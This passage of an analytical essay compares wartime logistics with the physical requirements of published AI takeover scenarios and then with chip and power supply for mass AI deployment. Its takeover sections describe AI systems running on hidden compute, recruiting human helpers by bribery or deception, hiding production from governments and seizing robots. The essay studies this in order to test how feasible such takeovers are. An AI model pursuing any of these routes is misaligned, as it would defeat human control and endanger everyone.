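By the end of September the army was repairing 1,500 vehicles a day. Tired drivers had driven overloaded vehicles too fast and neglected routine maintenance. Accidents caused about a third of vehicle replacements. Tyres were a particular problem, partly because soldiers had littered the roads with the sharp lids of ration tins, and the reserve of spares soon ran out.

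Officials had planned on a replacement rate of 2% for cargo trucks, but by the end of the year they wanted 8% for the standard 2½-ton truck and 6% for the 10-ton trailer combinations. At the end of November, a truck company with 48 vehicles on paper had only about 30 available.

When the armies did stop, they also stopped for longer than the pause planned at the Seine. At the end of September Bradley's army group asked for 100,000 tons on top of its daily needs, to replace missing equipment and build up minimum reserves. The Communications Zone replied that it could not build up substantial stocks near the front for about sixty days. Meanwhile the army had to put off building forward airfields and preparing its troops and equipment for winter.

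*The Tyranny of Logistics* largely rejects the idea that the pursuit proves the planners were far too conservative, because the sixteen divisions beyond the Seine were not getting full support and the makeshift arrangements could not have lasted. That is a fair defence of the planners' figures as estimates of what the supply services could sustain, but the figures were misleading for Eisenhower's decision about whether to stop at the Seine. If he had followed the plan, the Germans would have had at least a month to prepare defences in northern France and Belgium. By continuing, he gained both regions and the port of Antwerp in about three weeks. Those gains were probably well worth two months of shortages at the border.

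### Were the plans useless?

Van Creveld judged the Allied planners more harshly, arguing that they had been too cautious and that their very detailed schedules became useless soon after the fighting began. The armies did well when commanders ignored the schedules and improvised. This view of 1944 fits his wider argument that armies have usually managed to fend for themselves in the field.

Manning objects in his Book and Sword review that van Creveld never explains what the planners should have done with their time instead. His own answer is a remark usually credited to Eisenhower, that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Events later in 1944 support it. In November, American transport officers prepared for another breakthrough by choosing camps near the front for eighty truck companies and arranging for one headquarters to control them. The breakthrough never came, but when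 the Germans attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December, the officers already knew which trucks they could spare and who would command them, so they quickly adapted the same arrangements. By the end of the month they had moved more than 2,500 trucks from ports and other routine work to the emergency.

Improvisation also depended on earlier planning. The trucks that the Communications Zone seized in August, and the fuel they burned, had reached France because somebody had scheduled the ships. The planners also learned from the pursuit. According to *Movements and Distribution*, a later chapter of the official history, the Americans prepared for a rapid and sustained drive into Germany in March 1945. Trucks were to carry most of the load at first, with railways following as early as possible. Transport was still the main limit on the advance, but the supply services had far more of it than during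 the pursuit.

The military historian John Lynn criticised both van Creveld's history and his doubts about planning. Van Creveld argued that methods of supply changed little between 1625 and 1914. Lynn took this to imply that earlier generals could have campaigned like Napoleon if they had thought to bypass fortresses and strike at the enemy's vital points. He agreed that armies could often look after themselves, but thought van Creveld overstated this and forgot other things a modern army needs.

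Lynn also thought that leaving out naval warfare and American experience probably distorted van Creveld's conclusions. Someone who studied the Pacific island campaigns would probably think better of detailed planning than van Creveld did, because soldiers landing on a hostile beach have only what was loaded onto the ships, in the right order, before they sailed. Soldiers on a road in France could borrow trucks and search for fuel.

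In *A Marine Corps Logistician Examines Logistics Planning and Execution During Operation OVERLORD*, Major Patrick Williams, a US Marine Corps logistics officer, takes almost the opposite view. He blames the halt on poor supply planning, unclear command and the decision not to seize the main ports in Brittany. His argument about command is strong. The Red Ball route crossed the territories of several supply headquarters, which argued over who should maintain it, and the army didn't put one authority in charge until October.

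The Brittany argument is weaker for September. The plan had counted on nearly 14,000 tons a day through the Brittany ports, but by then supply was limited by the haul from the coast, and those ports were 400 to 500 miles from the front.

### Captured supplies in Malaya and at Imphal

A calculation that counts only the attacker's own supplies will also be too pessimistic if he captures the enemy's. Japan twice relied on capturing British supplies, with opposite results.

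On 8 December 1941 the Japanese Twenty-Fifth Army, under Tomoyuki Yamashita, began landing in southern Thailand and northern Malaya. The army advanced about 1,000 km in ten weeks and took Singapore on 15 February 1942. Yamashita attacked with three divisions and turned down the offer of more because he doubted he could supply them. Many of his infantry rode bicycles, which needed no fuel, and engineers followed close behind to repair the bridges the British had blown up.

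The British retreated so fast that they left behind food, vehicles, petrol and ammunition, which Japanese soldiers nicknamed "Churchill supplies". They also abandoned airfields with stocks of fuel and bombs, so Japanese aircraft could move forward with the army. Even so, Yamashita was running short of shells when he attacked Singapore, and he later described the attack as a bluff. The British commander surrendered, although his garrison was much larger than the attacking force.

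Renya Mutaguchi had led one of Yamashita's divisions. In March 1944, as commander of the Fifteenth Army in Burma, he sent three divisions, about 85,000 men with their supporting troops, over the mountains to capture Imphal, the main British base on India's eastern border. They took about three weeks' supplies and herds of cattle to eat on the way, and after that were to live on what they captured. When his chief of staff objected in 1943 that the army could not be supplied across such country, Mutaguchi had him removed.

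Many of the cattle died on the mountain tracks or drowned crossing the Chindwin river. William Slim, the British commander, had decided to pull his forward divisions back to the plain around Imphal and fight there, close to his depots and airfields. The Japanese cut the road to Imphal, but aircraft brought in about 19,000 tons of supplies and 12,000 men. One Japanese division besieged Kohima, farther north, until its commander withdrew against orders because his men were starving. Monsoon rains made the tracks behind the Japanese almost useless. Mutaguchi did not end the offensive until July. By then he had lost more than half his army, and hunger and disease had caused many of the deaths.

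Geography explains part of the difference. Malaya had good roads, a railway and a coast. The Japanese controlled the sea and the air, and could move men and supplies along the coast by boat. Mutaguchi's troops had mountain tracks and very little air support. If the British had held Yamashita up for a month, he could have brought more supplies forward by sea and rail. Mutaguchi had no similar way to resupply, so a delay of a few weeks was enough to ruin his offensive.

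The other difference was how the British reacted when the Japanese got behind them. In Malaya they usually abandoned their stores and retreated to avoid being cut off. By 1944 they could stay where they were and receive supplies by air. Mutaguchi had recent evidence of this. In February, in the Arakan region near the coast of Burma, another Japanese force had surrounded a British supply base, counting on capturing its stores. The defenders held out because they were supplied by air, and after about three weeks the hungry attackers withdrew. An honest estimate for Imphal would have treated the capture of food as uncertain and included a plan for feeding the army if the British held out again.

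### Errors in both directions

The same few assumptions cause trouble in most of these campaigns.

| Assumption | What happened | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Units always use their standard tonnage | Two American armies were still attacking in September 1944 on about half of it | Too pessimistic |
| The attacker captures nothing useful | The Japanese used British stores in Malaya | Too pessimistic |
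| Units keep their own transport | The Americans immobilised three divisions and used their trucks | Too pessimistic |
| The army must avoid wearing out its vehicles | The Red Ball Express ran them hard and paid later | Too pessimistic |
| The enemy will abandon his stores | The British at Imphal kept theirs | Too optimistic |
| Vehicles wear out at the normal rate | The Americans wanted to raise the replacement rate for their standard truck from 2% to 8% | Too optimistic |
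| The receiving end can unload whatever arrives | Loaded trains blocked the Belgian railways in November 1944 | Too optimistic |
| The enemy will soon collapse | The Red Army kept fighting in 1941 | Too optimistic |

Captured resources also helped the Americans, though they had not relied on them. They captured a steelworks at Differdange, in Luxembourg, and used its beams in about 90% of the bridges they rebuilt in Europe. The Germans had also done less damage than expected. Engineers had prepared to replace half the total length of the railway bridges but needed to replace only a quarter.

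The Belgian trains show a less familiar kind of error. A planner who multiplied the number of trains by their capacity would have overestimated how much the troops received. By November the railways were carrying about 23,000 tons a day east of the Seine, far more than in September. But the armies liked to keep their reserves in freight cars, and the forward depots had too few workers and sidings to unload the rest. On 30 November, 11,000 loaded cars stood on the tracks east of Paris, and ten days later there were 14,000, more than double the number needed for normal operations. Some cars took twenty to forty days to go out and return.

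Most of the pessimistic errors involve measures that an army can keep up only for a short time, such as skipping maintenance for a month, running down its stocks or taking trucks from a division that isn't fighting yet. These measures act as a reserve that doesn't appear in the stock figures, and they eventually run out. A calculation based on what an army can sustain is therefore likely to underestimate how far it can go in three weeks, but extrapolating from those three weeks will overestimate how far it can go in three months. Patton made this last mistake in September 1944, when he wanted to drive on across the Rhine after his army had already used up much of its hidden reserve.

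Planners can allow for this by calculating both how far the army can advance and stay supplied, and how far it can get by using every stopgap. The second estimate should include the consequences, such as how many trucks would wear out and how long the army would have to pause afterwards. If Eisenhower had received both estimates in August, he could have compared the ground he might gain with the two months he would spend recovering.

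### Which campaigns get studied

Historians study supply more often in failed offensives than in successful ones, because they want to explain why an army stopped. When an army wins, they tend to treat its shortages as anecdotes about resourceful quartermasters. The German march of 1914, Market Garden, Barbarossa and the Russian advance on Kyiv all failed, so relying on these cases makes supply calculations look more reliable than they probably are.

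An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that staffs predicted a crippling shortage in 40 campaigns, of which 20 failed and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote about 18 of the failures but only 6 of the successes, a reader would find the prediction correct in 18 of 24 cases, or 75%, when the true figure was 50%.

Cancelled plans bias the record the other way. Eisenhower rejected the drive on Frankfurt partly because of supply, and the American government cut its 1943 arms programme. If the planners were right, there was no failed campaign for historians to study. If the invented example also included 20 cancelled plans that would have failed, the predictions would be correct in 40 of 60 cases, or 67%. Nobody can observe how the cancelled plans would have turned out, so the true accuracy is hard to establish even with complete archives.

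*Supplying War* draws on a more balanced sample than most. It covers the successful campaigns of 1805, 1870–71 and 1944 as well as the failures of 1812, 1914, 1941 and North Africa, which may be one reason van Creveld was so sceptical of planning. But he did not choose his cases at random. He could find no supply studies of many famous campaigns, and Manning notes that he concentrated on wars that were easy to research from the western side of the Iron Curtain.

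## Which physical steps do AI takeover scenarios leave out?

An AI takeover scenario describes, step by step, how AI systems could gain control that people cannot take back. Writers who worry about this have published several, partly to answer the objection that software in a data centre cannot beat people who can switch it off. Nobody has carried out any of these plans, so the logistics calculations cannot be checked against a real campaign. A staff officer could still ask of each one what every step consumes, who delivers it and how long delivery takes.

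Most of the steps depend on compute, energy, manufacturing or physical access. Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI systems. Physical access means having people, robots or other machines that can act outside a computer.

### Two scenarios from 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI takeover, sketched a very short route to it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, orders biological materials from commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to combine them. This produces a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) describes this scenario as Yudkowsky's "lower bound", meaning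 that he expected a real superintelligence to do at least as well.

This plan needs people only at the start. After that, the machines get everything they need from their surroundings, so there is no supply line to cut. The plan's feasibility therefore depends on whether the first factory is possible and how long it would take to develop.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that AI systems could win without being superintelligent. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he assumes that AI systems about as capable as people want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and he asks whether they would succeed. He starts with compute. Suppose that training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

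10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

Whoever trained the system could use as much computing power as the training took to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

The copies then need an "AI headquarters", Karnofsky's term for property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might rent it for them, or they might secretly use a company's own servers. If they already operated military equipment, they might hold some territory or make a deal with a government. From there they would build up robots and weapons until they could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky calls this part "necessarily speculative" and offers it as a set of examples.

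| Input | Yudkowsky's nanotechnology route | Karnofsky's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Absent | Quantified: enough for about 300 million copies for a year |
| Energy | Mentioned: the machines run on sunlight | Absent |
| Manufacturing | Supplied by people at first, then by the machines themselves | Mentioned: factories and robots, without quantities or lead times |
| Physical access | Supplied by one person, through bribery or deception | Supplied by human allies, or by robots that people have already put under AI control |

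Karnofsky gives no energy figure, but a rough estimate is possible. If a chip does 10^15 calculations a second and draws 1 kW including cooling, about right for AI chips of the mid-2020s, running 300 million copies at once would take 30 million chips and 30 GW, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors. In his main scenario this is no obstacle to the AI systems, because companies have already built the data centres and power supply for profit.

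This is a much bigger problem for a secret headquarters. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 MW, about as much power as 80,000 American homes use. Ten thousand copies would need only 1 MW. Better chips and software would lower these figures, and running chips below full speed would raise them. Karnofsky writes that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AI systems. By these estimates, such a property could house the equivalent of a large company's staff, but a population comparable to humanity's would have to stay in data centres that people know about.

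### Two scenarios from 2025

*AI 2027* aims to be much more specific, "as concrete and quantitative as possible". Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, though it presents its story as one of many possible futures. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race".

In the scenario summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, and AI systems run most of the economy by about 2029. The US and Chinese governments are in an arms race, and both pursue full automation over public objections. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people intended, would therefore not need to acquire factories secretly, because people would build them and give it control of them.

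According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the same blog, compute could limit how quickly AI improves, and regulations or the time needed to build factories could limit how quickly AI changes the economy. The AI 2027 scenario has only about a year between superintelligence and a mostly automated economy, so it depends heavily on how fast factories can produce robots.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that companies may well put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots. They also think it plausible that a superintelligence could manage without robots if it had just a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists several physical objections that the book takes up, including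 the question of how long a decisive technological advantage would take to develop.

Two assistants might be enough to start a catastrophe, but they could not keep power stations and chip factories running afterward. The Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* makes the related point that AI systems would seem to need self-sufficiency before they could wipe out humanity.

In all four scenarios, people provide the AI's first physical access, whether as dupes, allies, employees or governments. This is plausible, since companies and governments are keen to use AI. But relying on their cooperation resembles planning to live on captured supplies, which worked for the Japanese in Malaya but ruined them at Imphal. A careful planner would also work out what happens if people refuse to cooperate.

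### Fodor on research, factories and followers

James Fodor criticised the 2022 scenarios by Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra soon after they appeared. In Cotra's scenario, decades of innovation happen within months. Fodor argued that all three treated practical questions superficially, particularly those about research, manufacturing and the control of people.

He doubted that more or cleverer researchers would speed up science much. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific and economic progress has not obviously sped up. He also rejected a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that overtook human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. A computer can generate its own practice games because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Scientists, however, have to collect data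 from the world, and in many fields their instruments limit how much they can collect.

A reader replied that the number and intelligence of researchers must still matter a great deal. He cited the predictable fall in prices in many industries as investment grows, and AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In an older version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, the superintelligence begins by solving protein structure prediction. AI has since largely solved that problem, but no one has carried out the laboratory steps that follow in the story.

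Fodor argued that a nanofactory would take years to bring into use, however intelligent its designer, because people would have to obtain special equipment, test prototypes and learn by doing. Existing technologies also have long lead times. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and a new chip takes years to get from design to production.

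Fodor's examples are all peacetime projects, with large bureaucracies and no great hurry. American aircraft factories worked much faster in 1942, but they made types that engineers had mostly designed before the war, using materials and methods that were already understood. A nanofactory would have neither advantage, so the examples probably exaggerate the delay for ordinary weapons more than for nanotechnology.

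He also doubted that an AI could lead large numbers of people through text and video, because successful leaders have relied on personal presence and loyalty as well as bribes and threats. He also argued that governments could freeze an AI's money and blockade any territory it held. This is the weakest part of his case against the smaller schemes, because a laboratory assistant needs only a wage and a plausible employer. It is stronger against Karnofsky's headquarters, which would need many people to cooperate for a long time.

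### What became of the diamond machines

Yudkowsky called the tiny machines in his scenario "diamondoid bacteria". The computational physicist titotal looked for attempts to build them and found that a group of scientists had spent years on the first steps.

The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s, inspired by the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of assembling objects molecule by molecule. Its members planned to learn how to place atoms one after another into diamond-like structures using mechanical force, then assemble complex structures, run many assemblers in parallel and finally build a nanofactory that could make another. They expected to complete all but the last stage by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

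Almost all the resulting work was theoretical. One typical paper analysed a tool that would carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bond them to it and let go. The calculations exposed several difficulties:

- If two tools touched at the tips, they would tend to fuse.
- A tool could pick up hydrogen atoms from its neighbour, which would make it useless.
- When the tool pulled away, less energy was needed to take the carbon atoms back than to leave them behind. In simulations, the better of the two designs failed four times out of five.

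A later paper reported that this design worked every time in a more advanced simulation, but titotal finds the result surprising.

Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It worked on diamond for ten months and obtained a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and had more success. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon atoms on diamond.

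Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used this kind of probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after researchers first moved single atoms with one. titotal guesses that nanofactories of this type are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Earlier guesses were far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

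The review is good evidence that diamond machines are very difficult to make and that theorists can easily miss the reason. It is weaker evidence about other materials. titotal notes that bacteria already copy themselves and that researchers have built working devices out of DNA. The review also covers the history of a small, underfunded human effort, and readers who expect superintelligence expect it to work faster.

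### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to a logistics feasibility analysis. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked what an AI would physically need to kill everyone and ignored whether it would want to.

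For nuclear war, they assumed that an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They concluded that some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed, because there are so many people and they live so far apart.

RAND researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to reach the survivors after most of the people who maintain it had died. By then, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

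The last route was to heat the planet with powerful industrial greenhouse gases. This would take a few hundred million tons, less than the world's annual production of plastic. The researchers judged that this was a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, although they could not see clearly what an AI would contribute. Industry could make that much gas, but the difficulty would be running production on that scale without governments finding out what it was for.

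RAND concluded that an AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any one:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Vermeer calls each of the scenarios "immensely challenging", but he thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. The list of capabilities is more useful than the verdict on any single scenario, because governments and companies can check for most of them well before an attack, just as Vershinin's readers could count Russian trucks.

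### How much of the danger assumes easy logistics?

In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, one participant argued more broadly that much of the estimated danger from AI, though not all of it, assumes that a superintelligence can make logistics trivial. He said that nanotechnology of the kind Drexler imagined would let an AI's forces live off the land, without long supply chains. He accepted that such technology might exist, but thought it would take at least a year of real-world experiments. In the meantime, the AI would have to get its chips and robots in the ordinary way, which would give people time to notice, restrict what it could do or bargain with it.

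Another participant disagreed, even assuming that exotic nanotechnology was impossible. He expected a superintelligence to earn or steal large sums within days or weeks, break into most computer systems and get people to work for it by hiring, bribing, threatening or tricking them. The first participant accepted that an AI could win by gradually taking over human industry. The two mostly disagreed about whether it could win before people had time to respond.

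The claim fits Yudkowsky's route very well, since self-copying machines remove nearly every supply problem after the first week. It fits Karnofsky's scenario and *AI 2027* far less well. Their logistics are ordinary and slow, but people do most of the work themselves, either for profit or out of fear of a rival. Nobody has measured how much of researchers' estimates of the danger depends on each kind of scenario, so the word "much" in the claim is a guess.

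### Is a scenario only an illustration?

Defenders of these scenarios often reply that the scenarios are illustrations, not plans. Yudkowsky had been calling his nanotechnology story a "concrete illustration" for years before 2022. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. If asked how he will lose, he may suggest an attack on his king, and showing that this attack would fail does not improve his chances much.

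LessWrong readers discussing *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* argued about whether a flaw in one proposed mechanism should make the overall warning less credible. One critic compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps warning that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The critic said she may be right, but the other passengers should believe her a little less. A defender answered that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were just one way a saboteur might do it. The critic replied that if the boilers had been offered as the clearest way to sink the ship, their soundness was still some evidence against the prediction.

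Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one of ten independent, equally promising routes to takeover would work. Ruling out one route lowers the chance to 46%. If that route instead had a 30% chance of working on its own, ruling it out would lower the total from 50% to 29%. The critic is therefore right that the estimate should fall, though it may not fall far, as the defender argues.

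Many of the routes to AI takeover use the same laboratories, data centres and human helpers, so they are not independent. Evidence that laboratory work cannot go much faster, for example, would make every route that involves inventing something new less plausible.

The reply also weakens the example it defends, because if refuting an example barely matters, its vivid detail should barely persuade anyone either. The reply is only a limited defense of *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate and gives dates, so anyone can check in early 2028 whether superintelligence has arrived.

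### Could a better planner find a way?

A different reply is that a superintelligence may find a route that its critics cannot imagine. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, made this case in the comments on titotal's review. He agreed that ordinary human research would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but he expected a million superintelligences to be able to do far more research in a few years than humanity has done so far. They could also choose whichever material proved easiest. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and of a diamond one at about 5%, though he said the first number was a guess.

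titotal accepted that a self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria was very probably possible in some material, but still expected the million superintelligences to fail within a few years. An AI that employed people in a laboratory would have to work at human speed. An AI that wanted to replace them would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build first. Kokotajlo thought that a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most a few years.

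The time that greater intelligence can save depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. If each experiment takes a week, a thousand laboratories can run 52,000 in a year. But a design that needs 200 rounds, each depending on the results of the last, will take almost four years however many laboratories there are. A better planner might need only 50 rounds, which would take about a year, but nobody knows how many it would actually need.

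The Allied pursuit of 1944 gives Kokotajlo's reply some support, since the armies found transport that their planners had not counted, though those trucks were already in France. A clever planner can make much better use of existing resources, so the reply is strongest where unused resources are plentiful, as money and badly protected computers may be.

Kokotajlo's version can still be checked physically because he named compute, experiments and insight as its inputs, over a stated number of years. He also imagined the superintelligences being served by "an obedient human nation", which is a very large input, and titotal doubted that such a nation would keep the secret. An AI that commanded an obedient nation would already have completed most of a takeover. If a scenario doesn't specify its inputs, anyone can appeal to a better planner to dismiss any calculation, even one showing that the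 plan needs more electricity than the world generates.

### Does blocking one route block the others?

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. It also argued that RAND used too strict a test by asking whether an AI could kill everyone directly, since conquerors seldom do so. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population. In its view, an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

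The distinction between control and extinction is a serious problem for RAND's conclusion, and several of the obstacles RAND describes shrink once the AI is in charge. For example, an AI that ruled living people could make them maintain its power stations. The Dutch example is less convincing about the physical steps. The Dutch surrendered to a German army that was already in their country and could be supplied from just across the border. Counting only the deaths leaves out the German divisions that made further resistance seem hopeless. An AI would need its own equivalent, such as control of robots, weapons or essential services.

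The Observatory also argues that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario". This gives up too readily on testing the scenario. One good example could have refuted RAND's hypothesis, and the researchers thought they might have found one. A claim that some unnamed route exists can't be tested that way. The claim may still be true, and a government would be foolish to assume that nobody will ever attack by a route it has not studied. But the claim doesn't help anyone judge how likely the danger is or how soon it might come.

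People who make this reply could make it testable by stating what every route to takeover requires. The AI must run on chips somewhere, and the chips need power. People must do the physical work unless they have already handed over enough robots, and new equipment takes time to build. A study of these requirements could show that takeover was impossible before a certain date, or that it had become much easier, without guessing which route the AI would choose.

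## Are there enough chips and electricity for a rapid deployment of AI?

A rapid-deployment scenario, such as the one in *AI 2027*, is a forecast in which AI or AI-run robots do a large share of the world's work within a few years. This would require enough chips and electricity to run all the AI systems at once, and factories to build any robots. Researchers publish estimates of how many chips and how much power companies have bought, so an analyst can compare supply with need more closely than in a scenario where AI takes over in secret.

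### From the chip factory to the power station

An AI chip combines parts that only a few companies make. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the logic dies, which do the calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, which holds the AI model's data and feeds it to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the memory and logic dies in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into racks in a data centre, which also needs a cooling system and enough power to run both the chips and the cooling.

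Most of the lead times in the table come from *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. The grid figures come from Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024).

| Link | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships; 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one |
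| Memory | Bought at least 8 weeks before the chip ships; 2–3 years to build a factory |
| Packaging | Done about 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Large order of finished chips | About 6 months |
| Data centre, including cooling | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for the largest |
| Power station | Under 2 years for gas or solar; 2–3 for a very large plant |
| Grid | Up to 2 years for a transformer, about 5 to connect a new power station, about 10 for a transmission line |

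A developer can order chips while the data centre is being built, so the total wait is close to the longest single lead time and much shorter than the sum of them all. Grid works usually take the longest. According to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026), a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid works it may need take five to 15.

The supply of chip components limits the total compute available to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory since then. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they were already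 buying nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

SK Hynix said in October 2026 that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. The company benefits when customers believe this, but customers are acting on it. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Memory makers had stopped building factories in 2023, when they were losing money. Upcurious's *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* puts the first output from Micron's new Idaho plant in mid-2027. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* forecasts that new factories will ease the shortage of computer parts sooner, by late 2027 or early 2028.

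### How many AI workers can one gigawatt run?

To estimate how many "AI workers" a gigawatt can support, an analyst needs to know how much text the chips can produce and how much text a day's work takes. An AI worker here means enough output to match one person's eight-hour day on tasks that AI can already do. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

racks = site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per rack

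AI workers = racks × tokens per second × 86,400 seconds × share of capacity in use ÷ tokens per workday

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead for cooling and other equipment | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racks, at 140 kW each | 5,100 | 5,500 | 5,950 |
| Tokens the model reads per request | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens each rack writes per second | 10,400 | 125,000 | 417,000 |
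| Share of capacity in use | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Tokens per workday | 8 million | 2.9 million | 800,000 |
| **AI workers** | **290,000** | **12 million** | **210 million** |

The assumptions come from the following sources:

- **Power.** A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 140 kW, or just under 2 kW per chip. As a check, Epoch AI (2026) estimates the power and computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, and its figures imply about 155 kW for the same amount of computing.
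- **Output.** Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what 48,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The total is 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for long ones. The table divides each total by 48,000.
- **Use.** The data centres that Epoch AI tracks typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 50%, because a commercial service needs spare capacity for busy periods.
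- **Work.** According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which makes 800,000 to 8 million for a workday. The middle figure is 01.me's, which allows 57.6 million tokens a month.

The high case is about 750 times the low one, and very little of that gap comes from the electricity. The length of the requests accounts for a factor of 40, the number of tokens per workday for a factor of ten, and overhead and use together for a factor of less than two. Length matters so much because the chip has to fetch a stored record of the entire text from memory for each token it writes. A shortage of fast memory is therefore a particular problem for AI agents that work through long documents or large programs.

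The middle case agrees with a separate estimate. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the equivalent of 480,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. A one-gigawatt site with the same computing power per gigawatt as Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, enough for 13 million workers at the same ratio. This is only weak confirmation, because Epoch's range for OpenAI was 400,000 to 300 million workers.

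Other assumptions would widen the range. At 240,000 tokens per workday, Epoch's estimate from the speed of human thought, the high case would be about 700 million workers. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that harder work, with more context and judgement, could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. At 100 million, the low case would fall to 23,000 workers. Kimi K2.6 is also less capable than the best models of 2026, and larger models would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

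Suppose a rapid deployment means a billion AI workers. In the high case, they would need about 5 GW, which a few existing sites could supply. In the middle case, they would need about 80 GW, roughly twice the capacity of all the AI data centres in the world in late 2026, judging by Epoch's figures for the share it tracks. In the low case, they would need 3,500 GW, almost three times the capacity of all the power stations in the United States. Deploying a billion AI workers within a few years is therefore impossible under the low assumptions and fairly easy under the high ones, so forecasters should first state how many tokens they think each job takes.

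The middle case looks possible by about 2030. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The 2030 figure is an average of 108 GW, and a billion AI workers in the middle case would use about 50 GW of it.

### A feasibility study made in advance

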